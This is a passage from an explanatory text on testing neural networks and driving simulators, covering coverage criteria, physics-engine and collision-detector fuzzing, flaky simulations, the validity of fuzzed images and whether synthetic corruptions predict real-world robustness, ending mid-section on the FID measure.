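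Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, argue that NLC is not a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give 100, and adding two more with +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The 2023 remedy was to ignore any test that lowers the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. The original order now stays at 100, while starting with +5 and −5 gives 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it only to 62.5. In experiments, changing the order lowered the result by up to 10.42%.

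A fuzzer runs its inputs one after another, so the coverage it reports under such a criterion depends partly on which inputs came first. NLC also has no maximum, so a team cannot use it to decide when to stop. The critique also questions how the 2023 study ranked the criteria, because the study assumed that a more diverse set of tests must have higher coverage. A team considering NLC, or any other signal, can avoid that assumption by running its fuzzer for equal times with the feedback on and off, and comparing the number of distinct faults behind the failures.

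## Checking that the simulator and the fuzzer work as intended

Three of the bugs that DriveFuzz found were in CARLA, the simulator that ran the tests. A fault in the simulator, the fuzzer's alterations or the oracle can produce a false failure or hide a real one. A hidden failure is worse because people rarely investigate a test that passes. Engineers therefore need to check each part separately before they trust a test result.

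### A check for each part

The specification comes first, and it needs to contain expected results that an engineer can test. For example, it should state that a car at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² stops after 25 m (v²/(2a) = 400/16 = 25), rather than only require "realistic braking".

The numerical solver is the code that moves objects forward in small time steps. A simple solver lets the braking car travel at its current speed for a whole step and only then lowers the speed, so the car travels too far:

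| Time step | Simulated stopping distance | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 26 m | 1 m |
| 0.05 s | 25.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 0.025 s | 25.25 m | 0.25 m |

Halving the step halves the error, as expected for this solver, and an error that did not shrink would suggest a bug. The step can also change a verdict. If a pedestrian stands 25.7 m ahead, the car hits her when the step is 0.1 s but stops just short of her when it is 0.05 s. A team should therefore shorten the step until the verdicts no longer change. This does not expose every mistake, however. If a programmer types 7 instead of 8 for the deceleration, the distances still converge, but to about 28.6 m, and the error is visible only by comparison with the known answer of 25 m.

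Engineers can also check sensor code against known answers. A virtual camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels should draw a 2 m post 20 m away as 1,000 × 2/20 = 100 pixels tall. Timing is harder to check because a still scene looks the same however late the picture arrives. If the camera lags by one step of 0.05 s, a car moving at 20 m/s appears 1 m behind its true position. Engineers can detect this lag by filming an object that moves at a known speed and comparing its position in each picture with its position in the simulator's log.

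The easiest check on the fuzzer's alterations is to set them to zero, as with the fog filter. A rotation of zero degrees should return the original picture. Extreme values also need checking, because pixel brightness stops at 255. If the code adds 10 to a pixel of 250 without capping the result, the value can wrap round to 4, which turns near-white into near-black. If a detector fails on that picture, the bug is in the fuzzer. When the fuzzer shifts a picture 20 pixels to the left, it must also shift the recorded positions of the pedestrians, or the oracle will compare the detector's output with the wrong positions.

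An engineer can check the feedback measure on a network small enough to work out by hand. In the two-neuron network described earlier, the input (0.9, 0.8) must give 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0. The engineer can then test the whole search by planting a fault and checking that the fuzzer finds it. The guided fuzzer that looked for the word "FOG!" should need about 4,096 tries on average, so if it is still searching after a million, it is probably not receiving its feedback.

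Two fake detectors are enough for a first check of the oracle. One never reports a pedestrian and should fail every test in which a pedestrian is visible. The other reports the true positions read from the simulator and should pass every test. If it fails one, the fault lies in the oracle or in the recorded positions. In a driving simulator, the engineer can also steer a car into a wall on purpose and check whether the test fails.

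The last check is to repeat a run with the same random seed, the number that initializes the random-number generator (not the seed inputs that a fuzzer alters). The two runs should match exactly. Runs with different random seeds should usually differ, and if they never do, the software probably isn't using the seed.

### PHYFU: physical law as the oracle

Physics engines, which calculate how objects move and collide, can have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and many of their errors appear only in unusual collisions. Fuzzing can search for these errors, but it needs an oracle (a way to tell whether a result is correct) for scenes whose correct result nobody has worked out. In *PHYFU*, Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023) derived such an oracle from physics.

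In the forward phase, the tested engines take the initial state, which is the positions and velocities of all objects, and predict the final state. In the backward phase, they calculate gradients, which describe how the result would change if the initial state changed slightly. Engineers use gradients to train controllers, for instance to work out which way a robot arm should adjust its throw.

PHYFU relies on a uniqueness property. Under certain assumptions, and with the outside forces held fixed, only one starting state can lead to a given final state. The fuzzer uses this in four steps:

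1. It takes a valid starting state, applies random forces, runs the engine forward and stores the final state.
2. It changes the starting state slightly and runs the engine again with the same forces.
3. It uses the engine's own gradients to adjust the changed start, little by little, so that its final state moves towards the stored one.
4. It compares the two final states and the two starting states.

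The backward check fails if the final states are still apart after a set number of adjustments, because correct gradients should have brought them together. The forward check fails if the final states match but the starting states still clearly differ.

Suppose a ball is thrown downwards at 2 m/s. After one second, with gravity at 9.8 m/s², it has fallen 6.9 m and is moving at 11.8 m/s. PHYFU might change the starting speed to 2.1 m/s, and correct gradients would then bring it back towards 2. Gradients with the wrong sign would move it further from 2, to 2.2 and then 2.3, so the backward check would fail. A bug that made the ball stick to the floor on landing would cause the forward check to fail, because throws at 2 m/s and 2.1 m/s would both end with the ball at rest in the same place.

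The starting states must be physically possible, or the errors may mean nothing. When Xiao and colleagues set the angles of a robot arm at random, over 70% of the states were plainly impossible, such as those with the arm's palm inside a hard surface. Brax, an engine from Google, simulated such states without a warning. PHYFU therefore starts from one manually checked state, runs the engine under varying forces, and takes its seeds from the states the simulation passes through.

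The PHYFU experiments covered four engines: Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Taichi from Taichi Graphics, and Nimble from Stanford. Each engine simulated two scenes, for a total of eight settings. One scene was always a group of balls bouncing between walls. The other was a factory robot arm, a snake of linked rods, a soft object that hops along the ground, or a jointed robot batting balls, depending on the engine. PHYFU generated 10,000 inputs per setting. Of the 80,000 inputs, 5,932 (about 7%) produced results that violated a check, including at least 400 in each setting.

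Xiao and colleagues class 341 of these inputs as possible mistakes by PHYFU because they show no clearly wrong pattern in position, velocity or gradient. The team had to choose by hand how close two states must be to count as the same, and a poor choice creates false reports. The 5,932 inputs also do not each represent a separate bug. By publication, the team had traced seven bugs with the developers' help, and developers had fixed two.

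The simpler checks might have caught some of these bugs. Nimble applied each push twice when several objects collided at once, so their velocities changed by twice the right amount. A three-ball test with a known answer would expose this. If two identical balls hit a third from opposite sides at 1 m/s, and the collision loses no energy, the outer balls should bounce back at 1 m/s. With doubled pushes, they would bounce back at 3 m/s. A test with only two balls would miss the bug. Brax checked for contact only at the end of each time step, so it could mishandle a collision in the middle of a step. Running the scene with a smaller step should change the result and reveal the problem.

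The other two examples concern only gradients. Taichi's compiler, which turns the simulation code into a runnable program, handled the forward phase correctly but produced wrong code for the gradients. Warp sometimes set gradients to zero because of how it reused stored code for the graphics processor. These bugs matter to a team that uses gradients to train a controller or search for failures, but they do not affect a robustness test that only runs the engine forward. The total of 5,932 therefore overstates the danger for ordinary testing. With the bouncing balls in Brax, for example, 669 inputs had gradients in the wrong direction, while 145 had position errors.

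PHYFU gives priority to seeds that are far from any seed that has already run without an error. Xiao and colleagues also tested this feedback by switching it off. The feedback raised the number of errors found by more than 13% in every setting, and by 195% in one.

The uniqueness property requires motion that is deterministic, non-chaotic and frictionless. If motion were random, the same initial state could lead to different final states. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow so fast that the search may fail to bring two final states together even with correct gradients. With friction, different initial states can lead to the same final state without any bug. For example, if friction slows a sliding block by 1 m/s every second, a block that starts at 1 m/s stops after 0.5 m, and one that starts at 1.2 m/s stops after 0.72 m. If the faster block starts 0.22 m further back, both stop in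 the same place.

Xiao and colleagues exclude friction because, they argue, engines do not yet support it well and users commonly set it to zero. This is reasonable for molecules or bouncing balls but leaves a large gap for cars, which cannot brake or turn without friction between tyre and road. The checks also miss consistent errors. If an engine sets gravity to 8.9 m/s² instead of 9.8, each final state still has a single starting state, and the gradients can still lead back to it, so the engine passes both checks. PHYFU is therefore useful alongside tests against known answers but cannot replace them.

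### Collisions that the simulator does not report

Many driving tests rely on a collision detector inside the simulator, and the oracle fails a run if the detector reports a crash. If the detector misses a crash, the run counts as a pass. This false pass is unrelated to how well the simulator resembles the real world, because the car did hit something in the simulation.

*ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) searches for collisions in CARLA that the collision detector fails to report. In one, the right corner of a car hits the rear wheel of a bicycle and knocks it over. The fuzzer checks the detector against three-dimensional boxes that CARLA can place around every object using its true position. It records an ignored collision when the boxes of the car and another object overlap by at least a set amount and the detector reports no crash.

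ICSFuzz starts from scripted crashes that the detector does report, such as a car at 20 m/s running into another at 10 m/s. It then changes the speed, angle and distance in small steps, on the theory that unreported crashes resemble reported ones. To compare it with DriveFuzz, Fu and colleagues gave DriveFuzz the same oracle. They also ran two altered versions of ICSFuzz, each for 36 hours:

| Fuzzer | Ignored collisions | Types found |
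|---|---|---|
| DriveFuzz | 12 | 3 |
| ICSFuzz with random changes | 65 | 9 |
| ICSFuzz starting from runs without a crash | 148 | 10 |
| ICSFuzz | 473 | 10 |

The results support both of its design choices. They provide less evidence about DriveFuzz, which has to make a driving system crash before the detector can miss anything. They also do not show what share of crashes CARLA misses in normal use, and the count of 473 includes many similar cases.

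Overlapping boxes do not always mean contact, and Fu and colleagues describe them only as an approximation. The box around a cyclist includes a lot of empty space, and a car's rounded corners do not fill its box, so two boxes can overlap while the objects pass a few centimetres apart. Requiring more overlap would exclude some of these near misses but also some real crashes, particularly with small objects. ICSFuzz measures overlap by dividing the volume the boxes share by the total volume they occupy. For a car box of 4.5 × 1.8 × 1.5 m and a pedestrian box of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.8 m, the result is only about 0.03 even if the pedestrian stands completely inside the car's outline.

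This doubt is greatest for light contact. For six of the ten types of ignored collision, Fu and colleagues list a slight graze as the only consequence, and a graze is hard to tell from a near miss. In the other four, some of the people or bicycles fell over or flew through the air, so there was almost certainly contact. CARLA's developers confirmed all the reported cases as bugs, and one received an entry in the public register of security flaws. It seems safe to conclude that the detector misses real crashes, though the figure of 473 may include some near misses.

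ICSFuzz does not check for the opposite error, a reported crash where nothing touched. A team can guard against both errors by logging the smallest distance between the car and everything around it, and having a person watch each run where that distance contradicts the detector's result. The logging takes little extra work because the simulator already has the positions.

### Identical runs with different verdicts

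In some simulators, the same test can pass on one run and fail on another, which software engineers call a flaky test. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) measured how often this happens in CARLA and another driving simulator, BeamNG. The study ran every test ten times and checked up to four requirements: staying in lane, keeping clear of vehicles, keeping clear of fixed objects, and reaching the destination. The table gives the share of tests with at least one pass and one fail, with ranges running from the least to the most affected requirement.

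| Simulator and driving system | Tests | Tests with both verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in controller | 1,000 | 4% to 16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (several neural networks) | 1,000 | 0% to 6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one neural network) | 100 | 0% to 40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | 22% to 74% |
| BeamNG, lane keeping on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% |

The rate depends heavily on the scene as well as the simulator, since BeamNG has both the highest rate and one of the lowest. Amini and colleagues suggest restricting tests to simple set-ups as one remedy, but tests on an empty road cannot establish whether a car avoids other traffic.

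Another remedy is to discard flaky tests, but this would also discard possible failures of the driving system. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) removed the 1% to 5% of tests that were flaky from its dataset. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 flaky tests in CARLA, and only one contained something physically impossible: the streets vanished, leaving the car with no ground beneath it. In the others, the car behaved erratically or the runs differed in small, plausible ways, such as the car narrowly avoiding a bicycle in one run and hitting it in another.

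Running a test only once can miss failures that repeated runs would find. With Pylot, running 1,000 random tests once each found 19 in which the car came too close to another vehicle, while running each test ten times found 66. For CARLA's built-in controller, Amini and colleagues report 645 failures with ten runs per test and none with single runs. This much larger gap is hard to reconcile with their finding that only 66 in 1,000 such tests passed on some runs and failed on others.

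More recently, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found the problem in a newer version of CARLA. They ran 220 standard scenarios ten times each with a driving system called TransFuser++, and counted a scenario as flaky if the number of violations of at least one rule varied between runs. By that measure, 96 scenarios (43.6%) were flaky. This definition is broader than a changed verdict, because a car that runs one red light in one run and two in the next has failed both times. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, with a different driving system, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky by the same measure.

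The variation can come from the simulator or from random choices made by the driving system. Osikowicz and colleagues separated the two by recording all of the driving system's inputs and commands, then finding where two recordings first differed. If the sensor readings differ before any command does, the simulator is responsible. In CARLA, 217 of the 220 scenarios diverged within the first three sensor readings, which suggests that the cause is how the simulator sets up a scene. These small differences then grew. In one scenario, a neighbouring car pulled ahead and cut in on some runs, causing a severe crash, and stayed behind on others, causing a milder one.

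Osikowicz and colleagues suggest several causes. A simulator may run several tasks at once, and their order can change from run to run. Computers round numbers, so the order of operations can change the result of a calculation. For example, in double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. If software schedules its tasks by the real clock instead of the simulated one, a slow computer can produce a different run from a fast one. They also mention a known problem in this CARLA version's collision detector, which may explain why collisions with vehicles were among the least repeatable results.

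Where a team cannot remove the variation, it has to repeat its tests. If a scenario fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A team needs 5 runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure if the scenario fails half the time, 29 if it fails one time in ten, and 299 if it fails one time in a hundred. The ten runs in both studies are enough to show that flakiness is common, but they would miss a one-in-ten failure about 35% of the time. After ten passes in a row, a team can say with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is not above about 26%.

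Repeating simulations soon takes a lot of time. In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA scenarios took an average of about 13 minutes each, so 29 runs of one scenario would take more than six hours. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run which tests are flaky, so that a team can repeat only those. In the three set-ups they tried, the classifiers scored 82% to 96% on a measure that penalises both missed flaky tests and false warnings. But a team that relies on these predictions will run the missed flaky tests only once.

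*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) discusses running tests in two simulators and giving more weight to verdicts on which they agree. Comparing simulators can expose a fault in one of them, but not a fault they share. The comparison also works better for verdicts than for exact motion. Xiao and colleagues decided against comparing physics engines because different engines use different equations and solve them differently, so their results can differ when neither contains a bug.

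### Correct code and the real road

A driving simulator can pass all these checks and still fail validation, as the fog filter can at night. The simulated car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 25 m, as the specification requires, and this distance converges as the time step shrinks. Repeated runs agree, and the detector reports every planted crash. But on a wet road where the tyres allow only 4 m/s², a real car needs 50 m to stop from the same speed. None of the checks would reveal this error, because the 8 m/s² came from the specification and was never compared with braking on a real road.

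Repeatability does not show that a simulator is realistic. MetaDrive's runs were far more repeatable than CARLA's, but its scenarios had no pedestrians or cyclists. A flaky simulator does not reproduce the variety of real traffic either, because its variation comes from rounding and task scheduling rather than from drivers and weather. If a scenario fails in three runs out of ten, the 30% failure rate describes the simulator and the model under test together and does not estimate how often the car would crash on a road.

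## Whether fuzzed inputs resemble what the model will meet

A fuzzer can work as intended and still report failures that do not matter. If it distorts a handwritten 5 until anyone would read it as a 6, and the network classifies it as a 6, the oracle records an error because the seed was a 5. Before attributing a failure to the network, a team needs to know whether the altered image is still a valid input for the task, whether its original label still applies, and how likely such an image is in operation.

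Neural networks do not check whether their inputs are valid. Riccio and Tonella point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) that a square-root function can reject a negative number, but an animal classifier given a picture of a car will still return an animal. They call an input valid if a person who knows the field can confidently give it one of the task's labels. This definition applies to each input separately, so a fuzzer that produces only valid inputs may still fail validation as a simulator.

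### One digit under growing distortion

Suppose a network reads handwritten postcodes, and a fuzzer lengthens the tail of a 5's lower curve a little at each step.

| The tail | What a person reads | Still a digit? | Still a 5? | Likely on an envelope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is slightly longer | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| curls almost back to the stem | 5 | yes | yes | hardly ever |
| meets the stem and closes a loop | 6 | yes | no | yes |
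| winds on across the whole figure | a scribble | no | no | hardly ever |

Suppose the network answers 6 every time. With the slightly longer tail, this error will send letters to the wrong town. With the tight curl, 6 is also wrong, but the error may affect only one letter a year. Once the loop has closed, 6 is correct and the oracle is wrong to reject it. The scribble has no correct digit, and the right response may be to pass the envelope to a person.

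Whether an input is valid does not determine how likely the model is to meet it. Riccio and Tonella note that a digitally modified image of a dog may remain recognisable as an animal while looking extremely unrealistic. Conversely, a scanner will eventually deliver a blank or smeared image, which is invalid. The post office would want to test the network on such images, with an oracle that requires it to decline to answer.

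How likely a kind of image damage is also depends on its cause, which may not be clear from the image. Motion and a badly focused lens can blur a picture in similar ways, but a fixed-focus camera on a car shakes every day and may never lose focus. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) notes that benchmarks usually group image damage to suit their own design rather than by how the image formed.

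### What the filters let through and what they throw away

The filter that needs the least computation limits how many pixels can change. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Turning a 5 into a 6 by closing a gap might change only six of them, less than 1%, so a filter that allows changes to 2% of the pixels would accept the new 6 with the label 5. It would reject a 5 drawn with a thicker pen, which might change 60 pixels, or about 8%, even though such a 5 is ordinary on an envelope.

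Limits can also fail because changes add up. Riccio and Tonella found that the pixel-changing tools they studied either had no limit or limited each change separately, so a series of permitted changes could ruin a picture. They suggest measuring the distance from the original seed instead, which is close to what DeepHunter does.

Another approach is to use only alterations that should preserve meaning, such as small rotations, blurs and changes of contrast. The safe range depends on the picture, since an 8 turned upside down is still an 8 but a 6 becomes a 9. For detectors, motion blur also makes the correct bounding box ambiguous. If a pedestrian 40 pixels wide moves 30 pixels sideways while the shutter is open, the boxes around her first and last positions overlap by only 10 of the 70 columns they cover together, or 14%. Many benchmarks count a detection as correct only if the overlap is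 at least 50%. *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (2020) observes that the labels in a blurred version of COCO, a standard detection dataset, do not deal with this ambiguity.

Even standard benchmarks can damage pictures so much that the object is hidden. The best known is ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five severities, to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. *SwordBench* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses these pictures, omits the highest severity because the damage often hides the object. Milder alterations can leave pictures readable but artificial. Marijan and Gotlieb report this criticism of DeepTest, an early tool for driving systems that blurs, scales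 and changes the contrast of pictures, in *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022).

A generative filter is meant to learn from the training data which inputs belong to the task. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) uses a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and another redraws the picture from that list. An autoencoder trained on digits redraws digits well and most other things badly, so the filter rejects pictures that are redrawn badly. Dola and colleagues set the threshold using pictures of clothing as examples of what to reject. The filter separated digits from clothing with under 2% errors of either kind, but separating intact digits from damaged ones is much harder.

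Closeness to the training data is also different from validity. Such a filter may reject a readable digit on a slightly grey background because every training picture had a black one, and it may accept a meaningless patchwork of familiar textures. It cannot detect a changed label, since a 5 that has turned into a 6 looks just like training data. It can also remove the unfamiliar conditions that a robustness test is meant to cover. For example, a filter trained on summer streets would probably reject images of snow.

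People can check both validity and labels, but they are slow, disagree with each other, and may not know what the camera records in operation. A reviewer might discard a nearly black frame as useless even though the camera records one whenever the car enters a dark tunnel.

### What people made of the generated pictures

Dola and colleagues applied their filter to tests from three generators: DeepXplore, DLFuzz (which adds faint noise) and DeepConcolic (which calculates inputs that activate chosen neurons). The tests targeted eight networks that read handwritten digits or photographed house numbers. On average, the filter classed 42% of the tests as invalid, including every test from DeepConcolic.

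These rejected tests also inflated coverage. In 72% of comparisons, they covered at least as much of the network as the accepted tests did. In one small network, 100 accepted DeepXplore tests reached 69% neuron coverage, and adding 100 rejected ones raised it to 81%. A fuzzer that uses coverage as feedback can therefore favor inputs that fall outside the task.

Dola and colleagues then put the filter inside the search. At each step, their version of DeepXplore tries to increase

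original goal + λ × closeness to the training data,

where λ sets the balance between the two. It produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for handwritten digits as the ordinary version, and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. These gains are real by the filter's own standard, but the same filter guided the search and judged the result, so they do not establish that a person would find the pictures any better.

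Riccio and Tonella had 220 people, recruited online, judge inputs from five generators. The tasks were classifying handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet photographs. Each generator produced 100 inputs for each of the two digit tasks and 20 for the photographs, starting from images of a 5 for the digits and of a pizza for the photographs. The network under test had misclassified all of these inputs. Assessors chose a label for each picture or marked it as outside the task. Two people saw each picture, and Riccio and Tonella dropped it if they disagreed about whether it was valid. In the table, the first figure is the share judged valid and the second is the share of valid pictures that kept their label.

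| Generator | Method | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | light, dark squares or patches | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | faint noise | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | changes the compressed numbers in a generative model | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | changes early layers of a generative model | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
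| DeepJanus | redraws the digit from altered strokes | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not applied |

Most of the pictures were recognisable. The bigger problem is that altering a picture can change its correct label, especially for house numbers, where on average only 38% of valid pictures kept their label. About 90% of Sinvad's house numbers were valid, but 91% of those were no longer a 5, so only about 8 in 100 of its reported failures were mistakes by the network (0.90 × 0.09).

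The DLFuzz result for house numbers is odd, because faint noise should not make half the 5s look like something else. The originals are blurry crops 32 pixels wide, sometimes with parts of neighbouring digits, and people may have misread many of them even before DLFuzz altered them. Ratings of the originals would show whether they did. The photograph results deserve little weight because they rest on only 20 pictures of pizza per tool.

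The comparison also casts doubt on generative filters. Riccio and Tonella tested Dola and colleagues' filter and another called SelfOracle, and report that the filters' decisions matched people's judgments 78% of the time on average, which they call a good match. But people accepted most of the pictures, so a filter that accepted everything would have matched their judgments about 88% of the time by the same averaging. On handwritten digits, neither filter rejected any of the 19 pictures that people found invalid, while Dola and colleagues' filter rejected 138 of the 459 that people could read. Its 42% is better understood as the share of tests unlike the training data than as the share nobody can read.

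*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used a similar design with 364 assessors. It left out automatic filters because they miss changed labels. That seems the right choice when there are few enough images for people to check.

False failures make up a larger share of the reports as the model under test improves. Suppose a fuzzer makes 1,000 altered digits, and 50 of them have become a different digit. The oracle will report nearly all 50 as errors, however good the network is. If the network misreads 20% of the other 950, that adds 190 genuine errors, and about a fifth of the reports are false. If it misreads only 1%, that adds about 10, and more than four fifths of the reports are false. Riccio and Tonella had seen a similar effect in earlier work, where failure-triggering inputs were more often invalid if the network was good.

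### Does coping with artificial damage predict coping with real change?

Individual test images may not have to look real. If networks that perform well on images with artificial blur and fog also perform well under real changes, artificially corrupted images would still be useful for choosing between networks.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, looked for this link in 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. A more accurate classifier tends to do better on every test set, so they first removed that effect. They fitted a curve, β, that predicts an ordinary classifier's accuracy on a changed test set from its accuracy on the standard one, and defined effective robustness as

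ρ = accuracy on the changed set − β(accuracy on the standard set).

If ordinary classifiers that score 80% on the standard set score 68% on the changed one, a classifier that scores 80% on the standard set and 71% on the changed one has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

Their main comparison used ImageNetV2 as the natural change. It is a new set of photographs that other researchers collected to reproduce the original test set. Effective robustness to artificial damage had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, accounting for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

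Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, reached a more favourable conclusion about artificial damage. They collected 1,000 real blurry photographs by searching Flickr for object names and the word "blurry". Every method that improved results on ImageNet-C also improved them on these photographs. Training on artificially distorted pictures also helped with paintings, toys and embroidery, where the best combination of methods cut the error rate from 63.9% to 53.2%. It helped little when the pictures came from a different country. A network trained on North American shopfronts had an error rate of 27.2% on North American shopfronts and 56.7% on French ones, and the best training method lowered the French figure only to 55.4%.

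The two studies disagree mostly because they measured different real changes. ImageNetV2 consists of new photographs, not blurrier ones, so resistance to blur has no obvious reason to help. Real blur resembles artificial blur, and resistance to artificial blur did carry over to it. Taori and colleagues leave open that a particular kind of artificial damage may predict a particular real change. Hendrycks and colleagues call their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which is too strong because they directly checked only one of several kinds of damage.

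Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They used images altered with ImageNet-C's 15 types of corruption at middle severity, and real photographs taken in snow, rain, fog and darkness. The networks' average scores on the artificial and real images had a correlation of 0.759. The correlation was 0.867 between artificial and real snow, 0.349 between artificial and real fog, and 0.270 between artificial brightness and real night. Artificial frost, which lays a picture of ice over the photograph, predicted performance in real fog better (0.680) than artificial fog did.

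Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that researchers do not need to collect such photographs. The evidence does not support that conclusion for fog or night. The average is also hard to interpret because the study did not subtract general accuracy, as Taori and colleagues did. Better networks may have scored higher on everything, which might be why frost appears to predict fog. The snow result is more encouraging, particularly since the artificial snow looks different from real snow to a person.

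In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) asked whether testing on artificially damaged video leads to the right choice between two learned trackers, programs that work out a camera's path from its video. They found that which tracker did better depended on the type of filter used to damage the video. DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of 43 tests with simple image filters, but DROID-SLAM had the smaller error in all 33 tests with filters that account for the scene's depth or physical structure.

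Thomas and colleagues compared combined filters, such as rain with altered contrast, with real drives. DROID-SLAM beat DPVO by 18 m in artificial rain and 16 m in real rain, and also did better in artificial fog and a real winter scene. With the evening-light filter, DROID-SLAM did better by 5.5 m, but DPVO did better on the real drive by 10.9 m. A brightness filter does not reproduce headlights, camera noise or automatic exposure, which may explain the reversal. But each condition had only one real drive, each on a different route, and the better tracker had already differed between routes in clear conditions. Two matches out of three is also weak support, since coin tosses would do at least as well half the time.

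The strength of the damage matters too. *CNS-Bench* (2025) shows that the ranking of classifiers can change with the strength of ImageNet-C's contrast changes, and a single average across strengths does not show this. A higher severity setting also does not guarantee a harder test. In the tracker study, DROID-SLAM's error in artificial rain fell from 112 m at the lowest severity to 88 m at the highest.

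One way around the problem is to change the lighting and camera settings physically. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) does this with 202,000 pictures taken by a real camera in a controlled set-up, and argues that existing digital alterations do not cover these changes. This method keeps much of the control that a digital filter gives and adds a real sensor, but the set-up has no weather or traffic.

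### When an unrealistic input is still worth having

Some failures count even if the input is unrealistic. TensorFuzz searched for inputs that made a network return "not a number", an output that is useless whatever the input. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) defines a machine learning bug as any imperfection that causes a discordance between existing and required conditions, without mentioning how often it occurs. However, whether such a failure counts depends on what the requirement covers. If the error needs a brightness of −7 and the camera software can only deliver values from 0 to 255, the network has broken no requirement unless somebody promised that it would handle any number.

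Security is the other strong case, because an attacker does not have to send natural pictures. Riccio and Tonella consider barely visible pixel changes more relevant to security testing than to ordinary testing, because such changes rarely occur in the field unless the camera malfunctions. Taori and colleagues likewise warn that their results are not a reason to abandon adversarial examples. An attacker who uploads a file can set every pixel, but one who puts a sticker on a stop sign cannot, so security tests need inputs that the attacker in question could produce, however rare they are in normal use.

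Strange inputs can also be useful in ordinary testing. Zhang and colleagues note that test data usually doesn't fully represent future data. An input that is rare in the training set may become common after a change of camera, country or season, so a team that keeps only familiar-looking tests will miss problems that arise then.

However, every reported failure takes time to review, and Dola and colleagues warn that developers who have to look through many meaningless pictures may stop using the tools. Repairing a model can also reduce its accuracy. In experiments by Taori and colleagues, training one common type of network to resist adversarial attacks made it more consistent across neighbouring video frames than its standard accuracy predicted. But on one of the two video sets, its accuracy was on average 8.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary versions. A team that trains a model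 to handle unlikely inputs should check that its performance on likely ones has not fallen.

Whether a test needs realistic inputs depends on the claim that the team wants to make:

| Claim | What the inputs need |
|---|---|
| The software can return an undefined value in use | The system can receive them |
| An attacker can cause a wrong answer | The attacker can produce them, and the tester knows the right answer |
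| The network misreads some legible 5s | People can read them, and they are still 5s |
| Network A copes with fog better than network B | They rank the networks as real fog does |
| The network misreads fewer than 6% of envelopes | They resemble real envelopes and come in realistic proportions |

The claim about envelopes is the hardest to support with a fuzzer. Suppose 10% of envelopes are smudged, and the network misreads 40% of smudged digits and 2% of clean ones. Its error rate in use is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%. Testing it with a fuzzer that smudges half its pictures will give an error rate of 21%. If the team knows the real share of smudged envelopes, it can reweight the results to get 5.8%. But if the artificial smudges are easier to read than real ones, and the network misreads 70% of real smudged digits, the true rate is 8.8%, and the team will discover this only by testing real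 envelopes.

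## How to measure agreement between a simulator and the real world

To check a simulator against reality, a team has to run some of the same scenarios in both. A paired test is one scenario run once in each. If the scenario is a car approaching a pedestrian in fog, the team can compare the camera pictures, the boxes that the detector draws, the car's path, or the test verdict (pass or fail). Pictures are the cheapest to compare because the team needs only a camera and foggy weather. To compare verdicts, the team needs a car, a test track and a dummy pedestrian.

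*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure the difference between simulated and real driving tests or try to reduce it. Although 94% of the studies report some measurement or validation, only 61 (26%) measure more than one of four things: sensor data, the driving system's behaviour, the vehicle's motion and safety outcomes. Agreement on one of these does not guarantee agreement on another.

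### Pictures, outputs, behaviour and verdicts

The usual measure of visual realism is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A neural network trained on photographs turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and FID compares the features of the real collection with those of the simulated one:

FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(Σr Σg)^½).

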